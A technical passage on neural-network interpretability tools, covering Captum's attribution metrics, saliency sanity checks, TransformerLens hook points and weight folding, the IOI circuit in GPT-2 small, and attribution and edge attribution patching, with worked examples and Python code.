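Captum also includes two metrics for judging scores. Infidelity compares the change that the scores predict with the change that actually occurs. With φ for the scores and I for a random perturbation, it is

E[(Iᵀφ − (F(x) − F(x − I)))²]

For methods that already multiply by the distance from the baseline, *I* instead marks which inputs are reset to their baseline values, and the prediction is the sum of those inputs' scores.

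The result depends on which perturbations the user chooses, so a user could make either method score better. In the product example, returning x₁ alone to zero lowers the output by 6. Integrated gradients predicts a drop of 3, a squared error of 9, and gradient times input predicts 6, an error of zero. Returning both inputs to zero also lowers the output by 6, but integrated gradients now predicts 6, an error of zero, and gradient times input predicts 12, a squared error of 36.

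Maximum sensitivity measures how much the scores change when the input moves slightly. It is the largest value of

‖φ(y) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖

over inputs y within a small distance r of x. Captum estimates it by random sampling. Low sensitivity is desirable, but a method that returned the same scores for every input would have a sensitivity of zero and explain nothing.

*Captum* reports both metrics for a classifier of film reviews. Infidelity rounded to 0.00 for all six reviews, and maximum sensitivity was between 0.02 and 0.05. The perturbations were tiny, so these figures cover only inputs very close to each review.

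### Tests with randomised networks

The best-known criticism of attribution predates Captum. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether attribution maps for images depend on what the network has learned. In the first test, they compared the maps before and after replacing trained weights with random ones, both cumulatively from the output layer down to the input and one layer at a time. In the second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. This network could only guess on new images, so if maps reflect what a network has learned, its maps should differ from those of the network trained on the true labels.

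| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Passed |
| GradCAM, which scores regions by their activations in a late layer | Passed |
| Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU | Failed |
| Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the previous two | Failed |
| Integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the signs changed |
| Gradient times input | Looked similar, but the signs changed |

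Randomizing the weights barely changed the maps from the guided methods. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without a trained network. A person could see the outline of a bird in such a map and conclude that the network had recognised the bird.

With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after Adebayo and colleagues had randomised several blocks of layers, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. When the ranking included the signs of the scores, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. The method did respond to the weights, but a viewer could miss the change. Much of the visible structure comes from multiplying by the input. In a picture of a white digit on black, every background pixel has a score of zero for any network, so the digit's shape appears whatever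 the weights are. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes that many methods gave sensible-looking maps of a handwritten zero for the network trained on shuffled labels.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argued in response that the outcome depends on the test images. If a picture contains one object, a map that highlights the object looks right for almost any network. The study instead put two objects in each image, such as a shape and a digit, and trained one network to recognise the shape and another the digit. A useful map should highlight a different object for each network. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed, and the study found no reason in these tests to prefer either. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) extended the checks to text.

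The reply weakens the general claim that guided backpropagation's maps do not depend on the network. It does not refute the original observation that the maps hardly changed when the weights were randomized, which matters to anyone using them to find faults in a network. Neither side could check the maps for ordinary photographs against a correct answer, because none is known.

Captum's developers cited Adebayo and colleagues when they warned that visual explanations can mislead. They also credit the same paper for Captum's NoiseTunnel class, which combines the scores from several noisy copies of an input. But Captum offers the guided methods through the same call as the methods that passed, and its list of metrics includes no randomisation test. Users can run one by scoring an input, randomising the model's weights and scoring the input again.

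### Language models and recent versions

Captum's developers kept adding methods after 2020. Meta AI (2021) announced layer-wise relevance propagation, developed with the Technical University of Berlin, for version 0.4. Other new methods search for the training examples that influenced a prediction. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum* lists one of these, influence functions, under version 0.8. The developers then retired Captum Insights, the library's interactive viewer. The package index now offers version 0.9.0, and Anaconda's page for *Captum* shows an update on 17 April 2026.

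The most important change for this history came in version 0.7, which added classes for models that generate text. Gradient methods can't be applied directly to tokens, because tokens are discrete and can't be changed by small amounts. Captum therefore applies these methods to the tokens' embedding vectors and sums the scores within each vector. Perturbation methods can work on the text itself.

*Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang and colleagues, 2023) concentrates on the perturbation methods. Its example is the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". Replacing only "Palm" would create a city that does not exist, so the user might learn little about the original prompt from the model's response. The user can instead write a template with slots for the name, city, state, occupation and pronoun, and give each slot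 a natural replacement, such as Seattle for Palm Coast. The default score measures the effect on the log probability of a chosen continuation, which is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens.

With Shapley value sampling, the slots received these scores for three interests:

| Slot | Golfing | Hiking | Cooking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dave | 0.47 | −0.26 | −0.45 |
| Palm Coast | 1.08 | −0.88 | −0.27 |
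| FL | 0.61 | −0.36 | −0.35 |
| lawyer | 0.76 | −0.20 | 0.03 |
| His | 0.22 | −0.07 | −0.26 |

If the score of 1.08 is read as a change in log probability, "Palm Coast" makes golf about 2.9 times as likely. The male name and pronoun favour golf and count against cooking, which Miglani and colleagues describe as a potentially biased association. The example also shows that perturbed text is hard to keep natural, because sampling city and state separately produces places such as "Seattle, FL". Miglani and colleagues suggest grouping such pairs, which Captum allows, but their table scores them separately.

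They also scored four worked examples in a prompt that classified film reviews. All four lowered the model's confidence in the correct answer, "Positive", and the example "I loved it, it was an amazing story!", labelled positive, lowered it most. This is a reason to test a prompt, but the result covers only one review and doesn't support a general claim about worked examples.

Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes* describes scores for the whole continuation and for each generated token. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which fit a simple model to many perturbed inputs, provide scores only for the whole continuation. For some models that accept images, Captum can draw the scores over the image. The *Llama2 LLM Attribution* tutorial applies gradient and perturbation methods to a model with 7 billion parameters.

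According to Miglani and colleagues, Ecco and Inseq, two libraries for text models, are built on Captum's attribution methods. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, part of a university course on the inner workings of language models, teaches attribution with Inseq. *Interpreto* (2025), a library for explaining transformers, cites Captum, but the citation alone does not show that it is built on Captum.

### Editing an activation and continuing the run

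Captum makes it easy to score the same input with several methods. The user still has to choose the baseline, perturbations and target, and do most work that involves changing activations. The main exception is the `LayerFeatureAblation` class, which replaces values in one layer with user-supplied values, runs the rest of the network, and returns the change in the target output. By default, it replaces each neuron separately. According to the Captum source code, the class uses a PyTorch forward hook to make the replacement, and removes the hook even if the run fails.

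The documentation describes the supplied values only as a baseline, with zero as the default. But the code accepts any values of the right shape, including activations from another run:

```python
from captum.attr import LayerActivation, LayerFeatureAblation

layer = model.conv1
stored = LayerActivation(model, layer).attribute(other_input)
effects = LayerFeatureAblation(model, layer).attribute(
    x, layer_baselines=stored, target=1)
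```

This amounts to activation patching on one neuron at a time. Each score is y(a) − y(a′), the effect defined in the first section with its sign reversed. A researcher could have run simple patching experiments with Captum, although they did not go by that name in the library. Attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the same effect with less compute, also relies on quantities that Captum's layer methods calculate.

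The class works on one layer per call and returns only the difference in the target, discarding the altered run's full output and all activations after the edit. Captum's *API Reference*, in an edition from shortly before version 0.9.0, lists no general class for editing activations and returning the altered run. Users have to write their own hooks to change two layers together or to see how an edit in layer 3 affects the attention heads in layer 7.

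## Reading and editing activations with TransformerLens

To work out how a language model reached an answer, researchers need to change several internal values at once and follow the effects through later layers. Captum does not support this directly. Anthropic built Garçon for this work, and Neel Nanda then wrote a similar tool, TransformerLens.

### Garçon

A researcher can load a small model in a notebook and use PyTorch hooks. Elhage and colleagues built Garçon because Anthropic's largest models needed more than one machine, and this workflow had no obvious equivalent there. Garçon runs the model on a server, and the notebook connects to it. To launch a server, the researcher provides a name for it and the path to a model, and Garçon sets the number of GPUs and the other options.

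A Garçon model has named probe points, such as `layers.4.mlp.post_activation`, where the user can read or replace a value. The user writes a probe function that takes a save context for storing data and the tensor (array of numbers) the model has just computed at that point. Elhage and colleagues borrowed the convention of PyTorch hooks, so a returned tensor replaces the original and returning nothing leaves it unchanged.

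Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that the interface was unwieldy, because the user has to create a probe, run the model and then fetch the saved values separately. Saving every activation automatically would have been simpler, but a large model produces too many. The probe's function also runs on the server, so it can return a summary, such as the length of a vector, instead of the whole tensor. The save context persists between runs, so to find the text that most activates each MLP neuron, the researchers could run millions of examples and keep only the ten highest activations per neuron. Sending every activation to the notebook would have been orders of magnitude slower.

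Garçon had about 1,000 lines of code, not counting the Anthropic systems it depended on. Its developers judged it partly by how long a researcher waits to see the first result of a new experiment, a measure they took from users of the Julia programming language, who call it "time to first plot". Loading even a mid-sized model onto a GPU is slow, so Anthropic kept servers running with the models that people used most. Its researchers came to use Garçon for nearly all their interpretability work, including on models small enough to run in a notebook. Outside researchers could read the description of Garçon but not use it. NDIF, a public service for similar work, came later.

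### What Nanda took from Garçon

After Nanda left Anthropic, he was frustrated that open-source software was good for using and training models but offered very little for studying their internals. He wanted people without a company's infrastructure to be able to enter the field, and he argued in the TransformerLens README that many important problems needed only a small model and a free Colab notebook. His main design goal was to shorten the time between having an idea for an experiment and seeing the result, which is close to "time to first plot". He credited Nelson Elhage and Chris Olah with building Garçon and showing him how much good infrastructure speeds up exploratory research.

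The best-documented link between Garçon and TransformerLens is the hook point, a named place in the model where the user can attach a hook. PyTorch hooks act on a module's input or output, while hook points act on individual activations. Nanda wrote in the TransformerLens demo notebook that this change was "shamelessly inspired" by Garçon's probe points. Both steps, from PyTorch hooks to probe points and from probe points to hook points, are documented. The library's original name, EasyTransformer, also resembles `easy_garcon`, Anthropic's simplified wrapper for studying one prompt at a time, but this may be a coincidence.

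Nanda designed TransformerLens to run in the user's own Python process instead of on a server. This makes it easy to install but limits it to models that fit on the user's hardware.

### Hook points in a rewritten transformer

Versions 1 and 2 of TransformerLens contain their own implementation of the transformer, called `HookedTransformer`. When a user loads GPT-2 small, the library builds the model with this implementation and fills it with the published weights. Plain PyTorch hooks are limited mainly because they attach only to modules. `HookedTransformer` removes this limit by passing each important intermediate value through a hook point, a tiny module that returns its input unchanged.

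Many of these values are inside the attention heads. At each position, a head in GPT-2 small computes a query, a key and a value, each a vector of 64 numbers. Position i attends to an earlier position j according to a score:

score_ij = q_i · k_j / √64

The head turns the scores for position i into weights A_ij that sum to one, called the attention pattern, and uses them to average the values:

z_i = Σ_j A_ij · v_j

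It then multiplies z_i by its output weights and adds the resulting 768 numbers to the residual stream. TransformerLens has a hook point for every step. These are the main ones in layer 0, with the shapes that the demo notebook prints for a prompt of ten tokens.

| Hook point, after `blocks.0.` | Shape | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| `hook_resid_pre` | 1, 10, 768 | Residual stream before the layer |
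| `attn.hook_q`, `hook_k`, `hook_v` | 1, 10, 12, 64 | Queries, keys and values |
| `attn.hook_attn_scores` | 1, 12, 10, 10 | Scores |
| `attn.hook_pattern` | 1, 12, 10, 10 | Attention pattern |
| `attn.hook_z` | 1, 10, 12, 64 | Averaged values |
| `hook_attn_out` | 1, 10, 768 | Sum of all heads' outputs |
| `hook_resid_mid` | 1, 10, 768 | Residual stream between attention and MLP |
| `mlp.hook_post` | 1, 10, 3072 | MLP neurons after the non-linear function |
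| `hook_resid_post` | 1, 10, 768 | Residual stream after the layer |

The prompt, "The quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog", has nine words but becomes ten tokens because TransformerLens adds a marker to the start of a text by default. OpenAI did not train GPT-2 with this marker, but attention heads often attend to the first position when no other token is relevant, and putting the marker there keeps information about the first word from being lost. Running the same sentence through another library without the marker will give different activations and shift every position number by one.

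Users read and edit activations mainly with two methods. `run_with_cache` runs the model and returns the logits and a cache of the activations, which the user looks up by name. `run_with_hooks` takes a list of hook-point names paired with functions, attaches the functions for one run, and returns the model's output.

The names are the same for every model the library supports, so a researcher can repeat an analysis by changing the model's name. Nanda used this to look for induction heads in about 40 models. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. To detect one, he repeated a sequence of 50 random tokens and measured how much each head attended to the token 49 places back. In GPT-2 small, head 5.5 (layer 5, head 5, counting from zero) scored extremely high.

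The drawback is that a single implementation has to handle many slightly different architectures, so its code is full of switches. Nanda advised newcomers to read a separate, simpler version first. Somebody also has to adapt the implementation to each new architecture, though version 3 reduces this work by adding hook points to existing Hugging Face models.

Users can still choose the wrong index when working with named hook points. The demo notebook's text describes ablating head 7 of layer 0 (removing its contribution), but the code sets the values of head 8 to zero. This raises the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from 3.999 to 5.453, and a reader who trusts the text would attribute the increase to the wrong head.

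### Weight processing

By default, TransformerLens rewrites a model's weights into an equivalent form that is easier to analyse. Most of these changes concern layer normalisation. Whenever a layer of GPT-2 reads from the residual stream, it first subtracts the vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation σ:

x̂ = (x − mean(x)) / σ

It then multiplies each element by a learned scale γ and adds a learned shift β. The result goes into a linear layer with weights W and bias b. Because the scale and shift are themselves linear, they can be absorbed into that layer:

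W(γ⊙x̂ + β) + b = (W · diag γ)x̂ + (Wβ + b)

Here ⊙ multiplies element by element, and diag γ is a matrix with γ on its diagonal. Suppose W = (2, 1), b = 0.5, γ = (3, 0.5), β = (1, −1) and x̂ = (1, −1). Without folding, the model computes γ⊙x̂ + β = (4, −1.5), and the linear layer then gives 2·4 − 1.5 + 0.5 = 7. Folding changes the weights to (6, 0.5) and the bias to 1.5, which gives the same output, 6 − 0.5 + 1.5 = 7. The division by σ is not linear, so it has to stay as a separate step.

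Another step centres the weights that write to the residual stream. If a component adds a vector c to the stream, then

(x + c) − mean(x + c) = (x − mean(x)) + (c − mean(c))

Every later layer subtracts the mean before reading, so the mean of c never has any effect. TransformerLens removes it in advance. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.HookedTransformer* describes two further steps that are also on by default. One centres the unembedding, the table that converts the final vector into logits. This shifts all the logits at a position by the same amount and leaves the probabilities unchanged. The other deals with the constant bias b_V in each head's values. The attention weights sum to one, so averaging the values always gives exactly b_V on top of everything else:

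Σ_j A_ij (v_j + b_V) = Σ_j A_ij v_j + b_V

TransformerLens moves this constant out of the head and into the bias of the whole attention layer.

| Step | What the user sees change |
|---|---|
| Fold layer normalisation | Weights and biases; the logits gain an explicit bias for each token |
| Centre writing weights | The residual stream has a mean of zero |
| Centre unembedding | Logits, but not probabilities |
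| Fold value biases | Each head's values and z, and the layer's output bias |

The original and processed models are equivalent only as long as nobody edits an activation. Setting a head's z to zero in the original model also removes the contribution of b_V. In the processed model, b_V has moved to the layer's bias, so the edit leaves it in place. The same code can therefore give different results in the two models. Similarly, a classifier trained on unprocessed activations may give different answers on centred ones. Users can load the original weights with `from_pretrained_no_processing`.

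Some newer models, including Llama, use RMSNorm, a variant of LayerNorm that divides by the vector's size without subtracting the mean. Centring the residual stream would change these models' output, so only the scale can be folded. Mistakes are easy to make in this code, so TransformerLens now includes a module, `transformer_lens.benchmarks.granular_weight_processing`, that tests the steps separately and in combination to find which ones cause problems.

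### Direct logit attribution on the IOI task

The best-known study with the library's early code is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), on indirect object identification (IOI). It examines how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The researchers measured performance by the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the other name's. Across 100,000 prompts, the difference averaged 3.56, which makes the correct name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one. The model preferred the correct name in 99.3% of cases.

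TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo* shows a quick, less rigorous attempt by Nanda to recover their findings. He used eight prompts, made from four sentences with each of the two names as the answer in turn. The first step was direct logit attribution, which divides the logit difference among the components that add to the residual stream. If c_k is what component k adds at the last position, and d is the unembedding vector for the correct name minus the one for the wrong name, then

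logit difference = Σ_k (d · c_k) / σ + (b_correct − b_wrong)

This formula depends on weight processing, which reduces each component's share to a single dot product divided by σ. With the original weights, each term would also need the mean subtraction and the scale γ, and the shift β would add another term. On the eight prompts, the shares added up to 3.552, the model's actual average.

The last part of the formula is the bias that folding creates, which mostly reflects how common a token is. The token " the" has a bias of 6.98, and " RandomRedditor", a leftover from the web pages used to build GPT-2's vocabulary, has −3.83. "John" has 2.90 and "Mary" has 1.60, so the bias alone makes "John" about 3.7 times as likely as "Mary" in any sentence. A researcher who tested only prompts with the answer "John" would mistake part of this preference for skill at the task. Using each name once as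 the right answer and once as the wrong one cancels the bias.

Nanda found that attention layer 9 contributed most to the correct answer, mainly through heads 9.6 and 9.9. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 pushed strongly towards the wrong name. The MLPs contributed little directly. But direct logit attribution measures only what each component adds directly to the answer, so it misses the earlier components that determine which name to output. It also treats σ as fixed, although removing a large component would change σ and therefore every other component's contribution.

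### A patching experiment, step by step

Activation patching can find the earlier components. The experiment in the demo notebook starts with two prompts that differ in one word. The clean prompt is "After John and Mary went to the store ...", and the correct answer is "John". The corrupted prompt replaces the second "Mary" with "John", which makes "Mary" the correct answer. The code below is a condensed version of the experiment that patches the residual stream at one place.

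```python
from functools import partial
import torch
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

torch.set_grad_enabled(False)
model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2-small")
text = "After John and Mary went to the store,{} gave a bottle of milk to"
clean = model.to_tokens(text.format(" Mary"))
corrupted = model.to_tokens(text.format(" John"))
john, mary = (model.to_single_token(n) for n in (" John", " Mary"))

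def difference(logits):                          # John minus Mary
    return (logits[0, -1, john] - logits[0, -1, mary]).item()

clean_logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
corrupted_logits = model(corrupted)

def patch(activation, hook, position):
    activation[:, position] = cache[hook.name][:, position]
    return activation

patched_logits = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted, fwd_hooks=[
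    ("blocks.6.hook_resid_pre", partial(patch, position=10))])
```

The logit difference is 4.276 for the clean prompt and −2.738 for the corrupted one. The last call runs the corrupted prompt, but just before layer 6 it replaces the residual stream at position 10, the second "John", with the vector from the clean run. To compare results, Nanda rescaled the patched logit difference p:

score = (p + 2.738) / (4.276 + 2.738)

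A score of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean answer.

Repeating this for 12 layers and 17 positions takes 204 runs. Some of the results are known in advance. The prompts are identical up to position 9, and GPT-2's heads cannot attend to later positions, so the activations up to that point are the same in both runs and patching them has no effect. Patching position 10 before layer 0 turns the corrupted prompt into the clean one, so it must give a score of 1, and any other score means there is a mistake in the code. In later layers, Nanda found that only position 10 mattered until layers 7 and 8, where heads moved the information to the last position.

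He then patched each of the 144 heads separately on the eight prompts. Heads 3.0, 5.5 and 6.9 mattered in the early layers, heads 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 in the middle, and heads 9.9, 10.7 and 11.10 near the end. Because TransformerLens has separate hook points for values and attention patterns, he could also test which of the two made each head matter. For the middle heads it was the values, so they attended to the same positions in both runs but carried different information. The early and late heads mattered through their attention patterns, so the positions they attended to changed with the prompt.

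Nanda credits activation patching to the ROME paper by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues, who corrupted the subject of a sentence with random noise instead of writing a second prompt. A carefully chosen second prompt isolates one difference, but the experiment then cannot find the components responsible for what the two prompts share. Both of Nanda's prompts call for a name, for example, so the experiment cannot find the components that make the model produce a name rather than a word such as "the".

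The result of patching also depends on its direction. In a January 2023 tutorial, a researcher who posts as StefanHex copied activations from the corrupted run into the clean one. Suppose either of two heads is enough to produce the answer. Copying one head's clean activation into the corrupted run restores the answer, so the head looks essential. Copying its corrupted activation into the clean run changes nothing because the other head still works, so the first looks irrelevant.

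### The IOI circuit

This kind of redundancy is common in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues identified a circuit (a set of connected components responsible for a behaviour) made up of 26 attention heads in seven classes.

| Class | Heads | Role in the example about Mary and John |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Note, at the token after the first "John", that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Look from the second "John" to the first |
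| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Look from the second "John" to the token after the first |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Tell the last position which name to avoid |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Look at "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Look at "Mary" and lower its logit |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Compensate when the name movers are missing |

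They worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. Ordinary patching measures everything that follows from changing a head. Path patching measures only the direct route from a sending head to a receiver, such as the queries of a later head:

1. Run the original prompt and a prompt with different names, and store the activations from both.
2. Run the original prompt again with the sender's output taken from the other prompt and every other head held at its original output. Record what reaches the receiver.
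3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's value with the recorded one, and measure the logit difference.

This requires hooks in many layers during one run, and activations from a run that the researcher has already altered. `LayerFeatureAblation`, Captum's closest equivalent, provides neither. Wang and colleagues published their code in Easy-Transformer, a repository that belonged to Redwood Research, the AI safety organisation where they did the work. Nanda confirms that it was based on an early version of his library.

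To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over prompts that had the same structure but three different names. They used the average instead of zero because zero is an arbitrary value for a head's output and gave noisy results. The circuit alone reached 87% of the full model's logit difference. However, a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers, came even closer to the full model. A circuit can therefore score well on this test without including everything the model uses.

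Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads when they removed all three name movers and the logit difference fell by only 5%. Nanda missed the backup heads at first in his quick replication because he patched one component at a time in a working model, where these heads do little. A stricter test is to remove the same heads from both the circuit and the full model and check that the two still agree. They agreed when Wang and colleagues removed heads at random or by class, but a search for the worst case found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference.

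The study also left the MLPs alone. Removing all of them after the first layer made the model fail at the task, so the 26 heads cannot fully explain how the model does it. In a follow-up, *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, a member of the team replaced more of the activations that the circuit treats as irrelevant. The average logit difference fell to 1.85, about half the original, and varied greatly between prompts.

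One prediction did succeed, which was that repeating both names should confuse the model if it finds the answer by avoiding the repeated name. With "Mary had a good day" inserted between the two parts of the sentence, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. Adding a sentence about John had no such effect. Wang and colleagues conceded that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. There is good evidence that these heads matter for the task in the intact model, but much weaker evidence that the circuit accounts for everything the model does.

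### The cost of caching everything

Calling `run_with_cache` without further arguments saves every activation, which is convenient for a prompt of 17 tokens. Attention patterns need one number for every pair of positions in every head, so their size grows with the square of the prompt's length. For the longest prompt that GPT-2 small accepts, 1,024 tokens, the patterns in 32-bit numbers take

12 layers × 12 heads × 1,024 × 1,024 × 4 bytes ≈ 604 MB

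The cache also includes the attention scores, which take another 604 MB. For a batch of eight such prompts, these two kinds of activation alone take almost 10 GB. By comparison, the residual stream at one point in the model takes 3 MB per prompt. A reader of StefanHex's tutorial had to rewrite the notebook because the original ran out of GPU memory on Colab.

By default, TransformerLens leaves out the separate output of each attention head after its output weights, because these outputs together are 12 times as large as the layer's combined output. Users can include them with the `use_attn_result` setting. They can also pass `names_filter` to save only certain hook points and `stop_at_layer` to end the run early. If a researcher wants only the attention patterns in layer 0, these two arguments reduce the saved patterns from 604 MB to 50 MB and skip the other 11 layers.

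A hook can save even more memory by calculating a summary during the run. When Nanda searched for induction heads, he hooked every attention pattern with a function that stored one score per head and returned nothing. Elhage and colleagues had designed Garçon's save context for the same purpose. Garçon normally saves only what users request, while TransformerLens saves all activations unless they ask for fewer.

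### Hooks as global state

Johnson, who wrote the Penzai library at Google DeepMind, objected that hooks are global state. The result of `model(tokens)` depends on the model, the tokens and any hooks that earlier code left attached. Johnson added that this is hard to reconcile with JAX, Google's framework for numerical computing, which is designed for functions that depend only on their inputs.

Penzai solves this by treating the model as data. The user inserts a new layer at a chosen place, which produces a modified copy. To edit every attention pattern, for example, the user selects the softmax step in each attention module, which turns the scores into the pattern, and inserts the new layer after it. The original model is unchanged, so it can serve as the baseline without any cleanup. The new layer appears when the edited model is printed, so it is harder to overlook than a forgotten hook.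 Users can also replace a whole component with a linear approximation, which is awkward to do with hooks. But this works only for models built from Penzai's own components, so Penzai too depends on rewritten transformers, and researchers who use PyTorch would have to change frameworks.

TransformerLens reduces the problem of leftover hooks but doesn't eliminate it. Nanda warns in the demo notebook that an error inside a hook function can prevent `run_with_hooks` from removing its hooks, and recommends calling `model.reset_hooks()` whenever results look strange. Hooks added with `add_hook` stay attached until the user resets them, and those added with `add_perma_hook` are meant to survive an ordinary reset.

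Johnson also wrote that TransformerLens did not support efficient text generation or computation on several devices. The documentation for version 2 lists a setting that splits a model across GPUs and a generation method that reuses earlier keys and values. These criticisms therefore no longer hold in general, though the listing alone does not show how well either feature performs. The objection to global state still applies to version 2, because its hooks remain attached to a shared model.

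## Scoring internal components with gradients

To find the heads behind the IOI task, Nanda ran GPT-2 small 144 times per pair of prompts, once for each head he patched. A large model has far more activations to patch. DeepMind's language model Chinchilla 70B, for example, computes 2.7 billion neuron activations for a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of every patch at once. Captum also uses gradients, but mostly applies them to inputs.

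### Three passes instead of 144

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, described the method as an incomplete project from his time at Anthropic and gave much of the credit to Chris Olah, Catherine Olsson, Nelson Elhage and Tristan Hume. Let the base run be the one that the researcher wants to alter and the source run the one that supplies the new activation. For a metric M, such as the logit difference, the estimate is

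M(patched) − M(base) ≈ (a_source − a_base) · ∂M/∂a, with the gradient taken at a_base

This takes one forward pass for each prompt and one backward pass from M in the base run. The backward pass gives the gradient for every activation, so each score then needs only a subtraction, a multiplication and a sum. The code below continues the previous section's experiment and scores all 144 heads. The corrupted prompt is the base, and `cache` holds the activations from the clean prompt.

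```python
torch.set_grad_enabled(True)
base, grads, scores = {}, {}, {}
heads = lambda name: name.endswith("hook_z")

def keep_value(value, hook):
    base[hook.name] = value.detach()

def keep_gradient(gradient, hook):
    grads[hook.name] = gradient.detach()

with model.hooks(fwd_hooks=[(heads, keep_value)],
                 bwd_hooks=[(heads, keep_gradient)]):
    logits = model(corrupted)
    (logits[0, -1, john] - logits[0, -1, mary]).backward()

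for name in base:                          # one entry per layer
    change = cache[name] - base[name]
    scores[name] = (change * grads[name]).sum(dim=(0, 1, 3))
```

Attribution patching saves more compute on larger models. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 heads, so patching each one at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. Nanda estimated that attribution patching takes about as much compute as four forward passes, or 30,000 times less. He conceded that the comparison is somewhat unfair, because a researcher could patch whole layers first and split up only the important ones.

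If the source activation is zero, the formula gives −a · ∂M/∂a. Apart from the sign, this is activation times gradient, which Olah and Satyanarayan had used with Lucid. Olah was on both teams, but that alone does not establish that the later method came from the earlier one. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) traces the approximation to papers from 2016 and 2017 as well as to Nanda.

### Where the straight-line estimate fails

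Attribution patching assumes that the metric changes linearly as the activation moves from its base value to its source value. Suppose the metric is a² and the patch moves a from 1 to 3. The gradient is 2a, which is 2 at the base.

| Method | Calculation | Change in the metric |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 3² − 1² | 8 |
| Attribution patching | (3 − 1) · 2 | 4 |
| Integrated gradients | (3 − 1) · 4, the average gradient from 1 to 3 | 8 |

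Swapping the base and the source makes the estimate too large in magnitude instead of too small. The gradient at 3 is 6, so the estimate for moving from 3 to 1 is −12, when the metric really changes by −8. If a starts at 0, the gradient is zero, so the estimate is zero whatever a's new value. The same thing happens with the KL divergence between the altered and the original model's predictions, a metric that some researchers use for circuits. It is at its minimum, zero, when the model is unaltered, so its gradient there is zero and so is every attribution score.

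The error usually grows with the size of the change. Nanda found the estimates decent for small activations, such as the output of one head, and bad for large ones, such as the residual stream. He recommended the method for generating hypotheses. A score that is wrongly high does little harm, because exact patching will expose it, but a researcher may never check a component whose score is wrongly low.

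Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, identified two causes of such misses. One is saturated attention. Suppose a head attends to two positions and one scores 10 higher, so it gets 99.995% of the attention. If patching the query changes the difference to −10, that position's weight falls almost to zero. But the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.0009, because small changes to the original scores barely affect the weight. They fix this by recomputing the attention pattern exactly with the patched query or key and using gradients only from the pattern onwards. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

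The other cause is cancellation. If patching a neuron raises the metric by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, the real effect is 1. Overestimating the indirect part by 10% gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the resulting scores. For the three neurons that this helped most, the direct effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0 times the total. The third neuron had no direct effect to cancel, so opposing indirect effects or something else must explain its result.

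They also tested how much computation the estimates save. For Pythia-12B and other models, they checked components with exact patching in order of estimated importance and counted the forward passes needed to find the ones that actually mattered most. Attribution patching needed fewer passes than every alternative they tried, and their corrected version needed fewer still. They then patched random groups of low-scoring components together to look for important ones the estimates had missed, which gives a statistical limit on how large a missed effect could be.

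### From components to connections

A circuit also includes connections, called edges, such as the route from a head in layer 5 to the query of a head in layer 8. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended the estimate to every edge in a model and called the method edge attribution patching, or EAP. For an edge from component u to the input of component v, the score is

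score(u → v) = (u_source − u_base) · ∂M/∂v

One backward pass is still enough, because the input to v is the sum of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream, and a small change to that sum has the same effect on v whichever component it comes from. The method then keeps the edges with the largest absolute scores.

Syed and colleagues compared EAP with ACDC, an earlier algorithm by Conmy and others that removes edges by repeated exact patching. They used three tasks whose circuits researchers had already worked out by hand: IOI, completing the documentation of a Python function, and predicting a later year. For every cut-off, they counted how many of the known edges each method recovered and how many others it wrongly included. EAP did best overall on two tasks, and ACDC did better on the third when it used KL divergence.

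EAP succeeded even though its estimates were inaccurate. On the documentation task, its scores explained 27% of the variance in the exact patching effects (R² = 0.27), and Syed and colleagues concluded that it made effects look about twice as large as they were. In the worst cases they examined, the edge came from the embeddings and the metric flattened out as the activation moved toward its patched value, so the gradient at the start overestimated the total change. An approximate ranking can still be useful for choosing edges, and running ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept gave better results than EAP alone. Syed and colleagues also acknowledged that the test relied on circuits found by hand, which are an imperfect ground truth.

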